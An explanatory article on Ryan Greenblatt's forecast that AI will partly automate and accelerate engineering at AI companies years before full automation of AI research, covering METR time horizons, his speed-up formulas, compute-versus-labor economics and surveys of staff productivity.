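# Ryan Greenblatt's thesis that AI will transform engineering at AI companies well before AGI

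## What did Greenblatt claim, and why would engineering change first?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their own AI models to help build the next ones. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Builds AI* that scientists have speculated about self-improving machines for decades, and that some observers see AI's growing role in the companies' research as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming. People disagree about how soon that will happen and what AI progress will look like in the meantime.

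Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety and security. In September 2025 he published a post titled *AIs will greatly change engineering in AI companies well before AGI*. He claimed that AI would partly automate and greatly accelerate engineering inside AI companies for something like 1.5 to 4 years before it fully automated AI research. He expected AI progress as a whole to speed up much less than engineering during those years. He thought the claim was in some sense obvious, since it follows if full automation is some way off and AI gets there fairly continuously, but he admitted that he had not thought through the consequences before.

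### The terms

Research engineering is building, running and optimizing the software, experiments and training runs that AI research depends on. An engineer might write code that spreads a training run over thousands of chips, or find out why an experiment keeps crashing. Deciding which experiments are worth running is a different skill, though the same person often does both.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning. Greenblatt mostly avoids the term, using it only as loose shorthand for a high level of capability, somewhere near AI that can do virtually all cognitive labor. For forecasts he prefers full automation of AI research, the point at which removing all human researchers and engineers would barely slow the research. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; SWE is software engineering), he defined "barely" as a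 slowdown of about 5%. He also uses a weaker milestone, AI research parity, at which a company would do better to fire all its human researchers and engineers than to go back to 2020-era AI. Humans could still be contributing a good deal at that point.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described the mechanism as a feedback loop. AIs that match the best human researchers do AI research and produce smarter AIs, which then do the research even better. If AI that merely helps engineers were enough to start this loop, takeoff could be close.

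Most of these forecasts use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a suite of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. For GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a month before Greenblatt's post, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

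### The argument he was answering

Greenblatt had argued in an earlier post that better training tasks would not push AI progress above its trend. He then heard a different argument for expecting AGI soon, which he later said came mostly from employees of AI companies. The argument was that AIs will soon complete engineering tasks that take a person a full working day, and that AI companies will use them to speed up their own research. Better AIs would then arrive sooner, making AGI much closer than the trend alone suggests.

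Greenblatt accepted that AIs would probably soon be able to do day-long tasks, and that this would change how engineers work. He doubted the effect on AI progress would be large, but he didn't treat it as negligible. The scenario *AI 2027* uses the term "superhuman coder" for AI that can take over all of an AI company's coding. Greenblatt thought speed-ups along the way would bring that milestone forward by around 30%, with much of the gain coming right at the end.

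To make the dispute concrete, Greenblatt defined an "8-hour AI" as one that completes self-contained 8-hour engineering tasks inside an AI company about half the time. A task counts as under eight hours if at least 20% of the company's research engineers, picked at random, would complete it successfully in that time with no more context than they already have from working there. The task still qualifies if the other 80% need most of a week or never manage it, so an AI that does half of such tasks is doing work that would take many of the company's engineers considerably longer than a day.

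To estimate when these AIs would arrive, Greenblatt treated a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite as equivalent to an 8-hour AI, because he thought that real work at a company is probably harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length. He meant this assumption to be charitable to the other side. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had found that the horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He suspected that a single model, OpenAI's o3, accounted for the faster pace of 2025, and he settled on 170 days for the next two years. Growing from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to 16 hours requires about 2.8 doublings, which take 1.3 years at that rate, so the estimate came out at the turn of 2027. His own best guess for true 8-hour AIs was somewhat later.

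Extrapolations of this kind are open to some doubt. Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of METR's early trend ran through that easier range, yet growth sped up afterwards, when one might have expected it to slow down. Greenblatt wrote in April 2026 that the horizon had doubled roughly every 3.5 months during 2025, and at that pace it reaches 16 hours around the middle of 2026. The exact date is hard to establish because METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded suite as nearly saturated.

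### What he expected from an 8-hour AI

Greenblatt expressed the help that engineers get from AI as an engineering speed-up, meaning how many times faster they would have to work without AI to produce the same value for the company. In practice they would run more jobs in parallel and take on different kinds of work, so the speed-up is an equivalent that could not be timed directly. For 8-hour AIs he guessed about 2x, once engineers had adapted, and he thought that more than 4x would be hard to reach. One reason is Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If engineers still had to do a quarter of the work unaided, the total could never go more than four times faster, however quickly AI did the rest. Companies can partly get around this by having AI do far more of what it is good at, but Greenblatt saw no strong reason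 to think that this would make a huge difference at that level of capability.

As a rough check he drew an exponential curve from a speed-up of 1.2x in 2025 to one of 60x five years later, when he supposed that superhuman coders would exist:

speed-up = 1 + 0.2 × (60 / 0.2)^(Y/5), where Y is the number of years from 2025.

At 1.3 years the curve gives 1.9x. Greenblatt warned that the answer is very sensitive to the 60, but this early on the curve the starting gain matters more. Replacing the 60 with 20 or 200 changes the result only to 1.7x or 2.2x, while lowering the starting gain from 20% to 5% reduces it to 1.3x. The starting gain was a guess, and he allowed for some chance that AI was slowing the companies' engineers down in 2025, so the check does not add much to the original 2x estimate. In November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*,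 he still expected that AI might accelerate research engineering by around 2x by early 2027.

He estimated that doubling engineers' speed would make overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. He gave a 15% chance that 8-hour AIs would make overall progress more than twice as fast. About 7 of those 15 percentage points came from mechanisms that don't resemble human labor. For example, AIs might generate enormous amounts of training data for their successors, especially RL environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks for reinforcement learning (training by reward). The other 8 or so points came from AIs doing the sort of work that the companies' staff do now.

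Greenblatt based the 1.5 to 4 years in his headline claim loosely on several extrapolations. At the 170-day pace, AIs would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks about four years after August 2025. He guessed that full automation of research engineering would take roughly two more years, and full automation of AI research another three months to a year and a half. If these gaps are even roughly right, engineers will spend a long time working with AI that is very useful but still can't replace them.

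### Why engineering goes first

Redwood Research's April 2026 post gives the fullest explanation of the order of events, based on how easy the work is to check. If an AI has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one but runs faster, it can write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat, for days if necessary. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because the tests expose it. Several AIs can write tests separately, so that a gap in one set doesn't go unnoticed. AIs also make poor choices and careless mistakes on other kinds of work, where they have a hard time recognizing them.

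When results are easy to check, the company can reward the model automatically during training, and the model can keep correcting itself on the job. For some tasks, the company can score results in training, but the AI has no easy way to check its own work on the job. Greenblatt thought that performance drops most steeply with these tasks, and that the further step to tasks that are hard for anyone to check matters much less.

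In Greenblatt's own trials, AIs made much more progress on software engineering than on AI research. He wrote an orchestrator, a program that coordinates many AI agents on one job, and set it to work on two easily checked software projects that would each take 3 to 30 person-years. The AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, starting from guidance that took him an hour or two to write, though the code quality was low. He also gave the system an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimized heavily. The AIs made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a bit over a week. This task was also easy to check, but the AIs were held back because they were poor at finding good ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each. Greenblatt did not disclose the tasks, and these are one person's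 trials.

He calls the missing ability taste and judgment, meaning the knack for making reasonable decisions when the right one isn't obvious. He thinks it is improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks. He suggests one reason is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, and that pretraining advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. METR's later tests are consistent with this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

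Most AI research at the companies is poorly suited to AI, because either checking a result takes an expensive experiment or someone needs taste to come up with the idea, set up the experiment and interpret the results. The parts that suit AI best look a lot like engineering, such as writing a fast version of a model design from a precise specification, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Some engineering is also hard to check. Finding out whether a change to a full-scale training run is both correct and efficient requires large, expensive experiments. Greenblatt therefore expected that superb performance on easily checked tasks would, by itself, give a moderate speed-up before something else became the bottleneck.

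By August 2026 Greenblatt was putting more weight on the ways AI research can be checked, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast he described it as "pretty verifiable". A company can train a model on miniature research problems, such as getting a very small model to a target score on eight chips, and can make as many of these problems as it likes. This is compatible with the April post, because the skill still has to carry over to experiments near full scale, where there are only a few tries. He called decisions about those experiments the least verifiable part of the work. He expected the carry-over to be pretty good but not amazing. If it is better than that, research will follow engineering sooner and the period he described will be shorter. He thought that AIs could by then match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but he didn't consider that very helpful.

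He had also underestimated how much AI's time horizons would differ between kinds of engineering. In 2025 he expected the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. In April 2026 he put the ratio at around 20 and considered well over 100 plausible. That implied a 50% horizon of between a month and several years, though the horizon at 90% reliability would be much shorter. The larger gap supports his claim that engineering will change first, but it is a problem for the notion of an 8-hour AI, which describes a model's ability with a single task length. His assumption about ordinary tasks inside AI companies was more accurate. He had assumed that horizons there would be half as long as on METR's suite, and he now estimated that they were a half to a third as long.

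### Could one split a long project into 8-hour pieces?

A reader of Redwood Research's blog doubted that an AI could be good at 8-hour tasks but not at longer ones. The reader argued that once AIs can handle tasks of a certain length, an orchestrator could split a project of any size into pieces of that length, and the time horizon on well-specified tasks should "just go vertical". The reader tentatively guessed that most tasks could be split into 8-hour pieces.

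In his later account, Greenblatt comes close to conceding this for easily checked software. An AI that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes can in principle carry on indefinitely, so past some point each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. He believed AIs were already well past that point on easily checked tasks that need no new ideas.

Splitting a project into smaller tasks works much less well without an easy way to check each piece. Suppose an AI succeeds at half of all 8-hour tasks and a project consists of five of them. If the failures are independent and nobody can spot them, the chance that all five pieces are right is 1 in 32. An easy check would let the AI redo the pieces that failed, but some would probably keep failing. Greenblatt points out that a 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks, and luck on each attempt matters less. In a project of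 twenty pieces, the AI might keep getting ten or so wrong, and an engineer would have to step in for those.

Someone also has to decide how to divide a large project into smaller tasks. Greenblatt argued in August 2025 that the skills people use for tasks of a day or a week are not enough for tasks of several months, whereas the skills for tasks of several months do carry over to tasks of several years. On the podcast, he estimated that an AI can learn as much about a large codebase in an hour as a person learns in perhaps a few weeks, but that it does not reach the understanding of someone who has worked on it for two years. Dividing a large project sensibly often takes that deeper understanding. Greenblatt has no measurement of how often, or of how much of a company's engineering can be divided cleanly. His answer is strongest for compute-heavy tasks, which the reader had set aside from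 the start. A company can afford only a few full-scale training runs, and dividing the work into smaller pieces does not let it do more of them.

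## How much does faster engineering speed up AI progress as a whole?

Greenblatt estimates that doubling engineers' speed would speed up overall AI progress by 1.15 to 1.2x. He reached this figure by reducing the speed-up in three steps. Engineering is only part of the labor that goes into AI research. Labor is one of two main inputs to research, along with experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test ideas. And research is only one of the things driving AI progress.

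### The 2025 calculation

Greenblatt assumed that making engineering X times faster helps a company as much as making all its research staff work X^0.7 times faster. Labor that is Y times faster then makes research progress Y^0.6 times as fast. He chose 0.7 because he thinks engineering is most of the labor in AI research, and 0.6 because he expected labor to matter somewhat more than compute. Both numbers are guesses, and he meant them to be charitable to people who expect a large acceleration.

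Research progress here means better algorithms and software. Companies also improve their models by using more computing power to train them, and in this calculation faster engineers do nothing for that. Greenblatt's central guess was that research drives about 55% of overall progress, with 65% as a generous figure. The rest carries on at its old pace, so on the generous figure:

overall speed-up = 0.65 × (research speed-up) + 0.35

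Doubling engineering speed therefore speeds up labor by about 1.6x, research by 1.3x and AI progress overall by 1.2x. Quadrupling it gives about 2.6x, 1.8x and 1.5x. Greenblatt used somewhat less generous constants, and his central estimate of the overall speed-up from doubling engineering speed was 1.15x.

By the same formula, engineers would have to be about nine times faster to double overall progress, even with the generous constants. Greenblatt thought 8-hour AIs would struggle to make engineers 4x faster, so his conclusion holds even if his guess of 2x is fairly far off.

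Greenblatt checked the constants against *AI 2027*, which assumed that a superhuman coder would make research progress five times as fast. His formula converts the 60x engineering speed-up he expected by then into a research speed-up of about 5.5x. This is a weak check, because he intended the formula for moderate accelerations. If engineering alone sped up enormously, engineers would end up waiting for the research scientists. He guessed that a superhuman coder's engineering alone would speed up research by about 3.5x, with the rest of the 5x coming from help with other kinds of work. So the formula probably overestimates the research speed-up at 60x, which is little evidence about whether it is right at 2x.

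### Working back from the superhuman coder

For his second estimate, Greenblatt drew the same kind of curve as he had for engineering speed, but for overall progress. The starting engineering speed-up of 1.2x converts to about 1.05x overall. At the other end he took the 5x from *AI 2027*, which converts to 3.6x overall, again five years away at the 2025 rate of progress. The curve is

overall speed-up = 1 + 0.05 × (2.6 / 0.05)^(Y/5),

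with Y measuring progress in units of one year at the 2025 rate. The result is 1.14x after 1.3 years, which was his charitable date for 8-hour AIs, and 1.24x after two years.

An obvious objection is that the speed-up changes the calendar. If progress is 1.2 times as fast, then a company gets through 1.2 years' worth of it in a year and reaches the steeper part of the curve sooner. Greenblatt allowed for this by letting Y grow at whatever rate the curve gives:

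dY/dt = 1 + 0.05 × (2.6 / 0.05)^(Y/5),

where t is calendar time in years. The early figures hardly move, to 1.15x after 1.3 years and 1.30x after two. But the superhuman coder now arrives after about 3.5 years instead of 5. Overall progress takes three years to reach double its old rate, and nearly half of the time saved comes in the last six months.

Greenblatt found that starting the curve at 1.2x overall, or ending it at 8x, brings the superhuman coder forward by only about half a year in each case. The assumption that the superhuman coder is five years away at the 2025 rate matters more for the near term. If it were three years away, the same curve would give 1.28x after 1.3 years and 1.7x after two, before any feedback. He also pointed out that his two estimates are not fully independent, since *AI 2027* arrived at its 5x in much the same way as he converted engineering speed into progress.

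### The 2026 revision

In April 2026 Greenblatt published a simpler version, in response to Anthropic's report that its staff put their productivity gain from a new model, Mythos Preview, at about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from serial labor acceleration. This is the number of times faster all the company's technical staff would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to do as well without AI. Starting there removes the step from engineering to total labor. The new formula is

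research progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

The exponents add up to one because Greenblatt assumed that staff who worked X times faster, with X times as much compute, would make progress X times as fast. If compute stays the same, only the first term matters, and a 4x acceleration of labor makes research about 2.15 times as fast. He now attributed about two thirds of overall progress to research, so the overall speed-up is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75x. Doubling the overall rate of progress would require research to be 2.5 times as fast, and therefore labor to be about 5.3 times as fast. Under the generous 2025 constants, the required labor acceleration was 4.7x, so the revision did not change the result much.

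The exponents are still guesses. Greenblatt thought that 0.7 or 0.3 for labor would also be somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a big difference:

| Labor exponent | Overall speed-up from 4x labor | Labor acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 21x |

Anthropic's estimate was more extreme than any of these. It wrote that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which suggests about 40x. In Greenblatt's formula, 40x labor makes overall progress more than five times as fast, and about 2.4 times as fast even with the exponent at 0.3. He was very skeptical of Anthropic's claim if "uplift" meant anything like serial labor acceleration. If the survey mostly measured how useful respondents felt AI was, the 40x figure isn't comparable with his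 numbers. He asked the company to explain its reasoning publicly or let outsiders review it.

He also compared his result with a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. As he understands it, labor in that model must be accelerated by around 8x to double overall progress. This would correspond to a labor exponent of about 0.44 in his own formula, well inside the range he considers plausible.

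### Are experiments the real bottleneck?

The labor exponent would be low if AI research mostly consists of waiting for computing power. A critic on the forum LessWrong argued for something like this in an exchange with Greenblatt in January 2025. In the critic's view, progress depends on picking the right idea and applying it to a big enough model. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some that work in large experiments show no benefit in small ones. Combining several improvements in one full-scale training run is harder still, because each can interfere with the others. The critic concluded that most of the insight comes from big experiments and the senior researchers who choose them, so running ten times as many small experiments would not help much. The critic also argued that if companies were short of ordinary engineering, they could hire more engineers.

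Greenblatt replied that his claim was about labor. He thought AI could plausibly become as useful as making OpenAI's researchers ten times faster, and that whether compute would then limit progress was a separate question. But he disagreed about what the labor consists of. Most of the people with relevant experience he had talked to said that fast execution matters at least as much as taste, and AI companies compete about as hard for good engineers as for research scientists. Hiring also doesn't settle how much AI labor would help, since no company can hire people who work ten times faster, around the clock, for almost nothing.

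Besides running more experiments, faster engineers can also improve each experiment and reduce the compute it uses, for example by writing more efficient code. Greenblatt repeated this point in the 2025 post and called it critical. If he is right, more engineering would relieve part of what looks like a shortage of compute.

The critic also argued that AI engineers use up compute themselves. Greenblatt roughly estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year in total if each ran a quarter of the time. That is comparable to a salary, and he expected the experiments to cost at least five times as much as running the AIs.

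Greenblatt and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than their argument suggests. The critic accepted that AI short of AGI could speed up AI research, by perhaps 2x at most. Under Greenblatt's 2025 formula, making engineering 10x faster makes research progress about 2.6x as fast.

They disagreed more about whether small experiments are informative. Another participant cited studies that ran old algorithms at new scales and new algorithms at old scales, and said the newer ones consistently did better at both scales. The critic answered that the advantage was probably larger at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) has since given this some support. It cites an estimate that better algorithms make the first stage of training about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, and about 2.5 times at the scale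 of the largest models. On those figures, small experiments still detect progress, but they could easily mislead a company about which improvements matter most.

### Cobb-Douglas and CES

Greenblatt uses what economists call a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which doubling labor always multiplies output by the same factor, however scarce compute is relative to labor. Enough labor can therefore make up for any shortage of compute. Someone who believes in a hard compute bottleneck would want a formula in which a fixed amount of compute limits output, no matter how much labor is added.

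The usual choice is CES, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

research progress = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. As ρ approaches zero, CES becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements: each is of limited use without the other, so progress has a ceiling if compute stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives ceilings for several values of ρ. The table adds the same formula's results for smaller amounts of labor.

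| Formula, compute held fixed | 4x labor | 100x labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 2.0x | 10x | no ceiling |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 1.9x | 6.0x | 32x |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 1.8x | 3.9x | about 6x |

The choice of formula makes little difference at 4x labor. For the period Greenblatt was writing about, before full automation, the weight labor has today matters more, and this is the uncertain exponent in his formula. The value of ρ becomes very important later, when a company might have thousands of times as much labor.

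The −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing, which skeptics at the research group Epoch used because they had nothing better. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero for AI research. Such studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, so extrapolating from them over many orders of magnitude requires a very strong assumption. They also measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI labor could be smarter and faster too. And a ceiling of 6x would mean that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could not make today's algorithms improve even ten times as fast, which Forethought considers implausible. It estimates a value between −0.2 and 0, with low confidence.

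The historical record also fits poorly with a strict version of CES. A reader of the note pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years to 2025, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew by three or four. If the two were strong complements, more compute should have become nearly worthless without more people, and companies should have been spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but they plainly weren't.

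One reply is that research needs large experiments, and that total compute is the wrong measure. Training runs have grown about as fast as the companies' computing power, or faster, so the number of experiments a company can run at, say, 1% of the size of its largest model has not grown much and may have fallen. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they make the largest model more capable as well as the experimental ones. Forethought answers that if these experiments were so important, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade as they became scarcer. This test is probably too strong, since the companies were also hiring rapidly and the extra researchers could have offset the effect.

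In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), further automation of coding matters less and less as a project runs short of experiment compute, and most of the later acceleration comes from better research taste. The model puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because the group had become less optimistic about speed-ups before full automation.

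### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labor can replace compute at AI companies. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies responded as compute became far cheaper relative to wages. If labor and compute were hard to substitute for each other, the companies would have bought only a little more compute per employee, and compute's share of their spending would have fallen.

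The result is an elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labor rises when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. A value of one corresponds to Cobb-Douglas. Higher values mean the inputs replace each other more easily, and zero means more of one is useless without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58, so by this measure compute and labor are good substitutes.

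They then repeated the exercise, assuming that research depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs. As training runs grew, the cost of those experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies devoted a larger share of their spending to them. This time the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a value of zero means that faster staff would add nothing to research progress unless the company could also run more large experiments. Greenblatt's chain of calculations would then give a speed-up of zero.

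It shouldn't be taken literally, partly because it rests on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which is what the second estimate is about. According to a later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio was constant, but there's little reason to think it was.

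Newer work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in September 2026, list this one as the existing estimate of how well labor and compute can substitute for each other, and call it inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also find the evidence on compute mixed. They too say the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve such extrapolation, but nobody knows how far it can go.

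Company spending gives a more direct estimate of the labor exponent. A company that divides its budget sensibly will keep hiring until another dollar spent on staff helps as much as another dollar spent on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that the share of research spending that goes to staff then equals the labor exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one third is close to Greenblatt's low alternative, under which labor would have to be about 16 times faster to double overall progress.

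That is probably too pessimistic. The estimate covers the cost of developing particular models, and the share for research as a whole could be different. More importantly, salaries reflect what companies will pay for additional people, and Greenblatt argues that making the existing staff twice as fast is worth much more than doubling their number. If so, the exponent for speed should be higher than the one for headcount, though nobody has measured by how much.

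An experiment could narrow this down. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labor and compute research teams get. This would be expensive, so they also suggest a version that uses AI labor instead of human labor. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A test of Greenblatt's formula would ask about staff who work twice as fast, rather than twice as many staff. If his central exponents are right, managers should answer about 1.46x for staff who work twice as fast and 1.37x for twice the compute. With a labor exponent of 0.3, the answers would be 1.23x and 1.62x.

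## How much faster has AI made the engineers at AI companies?

Greenblatt's formulas start from a figure for how much AI has sped up the companies' engineers, or their staff as a whole. That figure depends on how the companies would have done without AI, and they are unlikely to stop using it to find out. Comparing output with earlier years doesn't give a clear answer either, because engineers now do different work. Much of the evidence therefore consists of people's own estimates, which vary enormously depending on the exact question they are asked.

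### What "four times as productive" could mean

In Redwood Research's post on the Mythos Preview survey, Greenblatt separates several quantities that people call productivity uplift:

- Serial labor acceleration, which his 2026 formula uses, is how many times faster the staff would have to work to do equally well without AI.
- Parallel labor acceleration is how many times larger the staff would have to be, if the new people were as skilled as the present ones and knew the company as well.
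- Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The share of work done by AI could be, for example, the percentage of lines of code that it wrote.

Since extra people help less than extra speed, the parallel figure for the same company would be higher than the serial one.

The gap between the serial figure and current work acceleration can be much larger. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 24 of them on meetings, planning and other work AI doesn't help with. In another 8 hours she uses AI to write code that would have taken her 24 hours by hand. In the last 8 she uses it to build dashboards and run extra checks that would have taken 160 hours. Without AI, this work would take 24 + 24 + 160 = 208 hours, so AI seems to make her 5.2 times as fast. But she would never have spent 160 hours on the dashboards and checks, because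 they are worth only about 16 hours of her ordinary work. Her week is therefore worth 24 + 24 + 16 = 64 hours of work without AI, a speed-up of 1.6x. The share of work done with AI, 88% when measured in hours by hand, is an even worse guide to her speed-up.

Greenblatt thinks something like this was happening at the companies in early 2026. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he put the serial speed-up for engineering at about 1.6x. He thought engineers who compared their current work with and without AI might report a speed-up of anything from 3x to 20x, because they had moved toward low-value tasks that AI makes easy and tasks they previously lacked the skills for. In an Anthropic survey from August 2025, 27% of the work that staff did with Claude, the company's AI model, was work they wouldn't otherwise have done, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study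 Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guessed that AI sped up engineering by 1.2x in 2025. He estimated 1.4x for the start of 2026 and 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic by the beginning of April. He attributed the rise to better models and tools, and to engineers learning to use them and choosing work that suits them. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that month, he put the engineering speed-up there at 1.75x and serial labor acceleration at 1.55x. By his estimates, engineering was speeding up somewhat faster than he had expected. The curve he drew in September 2025 gives only about 1.4x for April 2026 and reaches 1.75x that autumn.

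In its forecast update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project mentions a later private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, settled on 2x for coding alone.

Greenblatt has low confidence in these numbers, which he bases partly on using the models himself and on talking to Anthropic employees. He doesn't go higher partly because AI-written code is sloppier than what engineers would write by hand, and often nobody, including the AI, understands well how it fits into the larger system. He thinks AI research can tolerate a good deal of this, since most experiments are small and fairly self-contained. He expected large differences between companies, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and Google DeepMind well behind unless its engineers were mostly using Anthropic's models.

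### METR's trials and surveys

To measure AI's effect without relying on people's impressions, METR ran a trial with open-source developers in early 2025, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. According to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20% on average. Kwa attributes the slowdown partly to inexperience with AI, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI companies now. The misjudgment is more of a concern, because the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, a reported 4x speedup would really be a bit under 3x, though nobody knows whether the error carries over in this way.

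METR's follow-up found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join a study that might make them work without it. Kwa writes that developers came to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could no longer run such a trial. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound, which seems right.

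METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method, using 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its technical staff did with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time its staff actually spent. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the actual times. This ratio is a form of current work acceleration, limited to tasks on which people chose to use AI, and the researcher who did the analysis regarded it as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

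In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed and the value of people's work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated the increase in value at 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated an increase in value of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, which METR took as a tentative reason to doubt that the other respondents' gains were as large as they reported. The 1.3x estimate is also hard to reconcile with the early-2025 trial, although the two covered different people.

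### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has asked its staff about their productivity several times, and the answers have risen quickly:

| When | Who answered | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x |
| September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code | 1.25x (median) |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 16 staff | 2x (median), 2.5x (mean) |
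| April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | technical staff | 4x (geometric mean) |

A geometric mean gives less weight to a few very high answers than an ordinary average does, so enthusiasts alone probably don't explain the 4x result. In the system card published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that the result matched the company's own experience. The Decoder reports a median of 4x from a March 2026 survey of 130 staff, and says Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

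Greenblatt's main objection was that nobody outside the company could tell what the 4x meant. The system card omitted the survey question and how long people had spent on it. If respondents were thinking of current work acceleration, 4x was compatible with his own 1.55x. If they meant serial labor acceleration, he thought 4x very unlikely, and believed that employees who had considered the matter in detail would say something closer to 1.5x. If he had believed that serial labor acceleration was 4x, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would have moved from four years away to about 1.3. Anthropic published more about the survey with its next model. Greenblatt wanted an outside party to question people who understood the different measures and had thought about AI forecasting, even if they weren't a representative sample.

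Averaging individual answers can also overstate how much a company has sped up. If half the staff work four times as fast but have to wait for the other half, the company won't speed up fourfold. Greenblatt accepted this point but doubted that it was the main reason for the gap. People may also be thinking of the tasks that used to fill their week, without having noticed what now holds them up.

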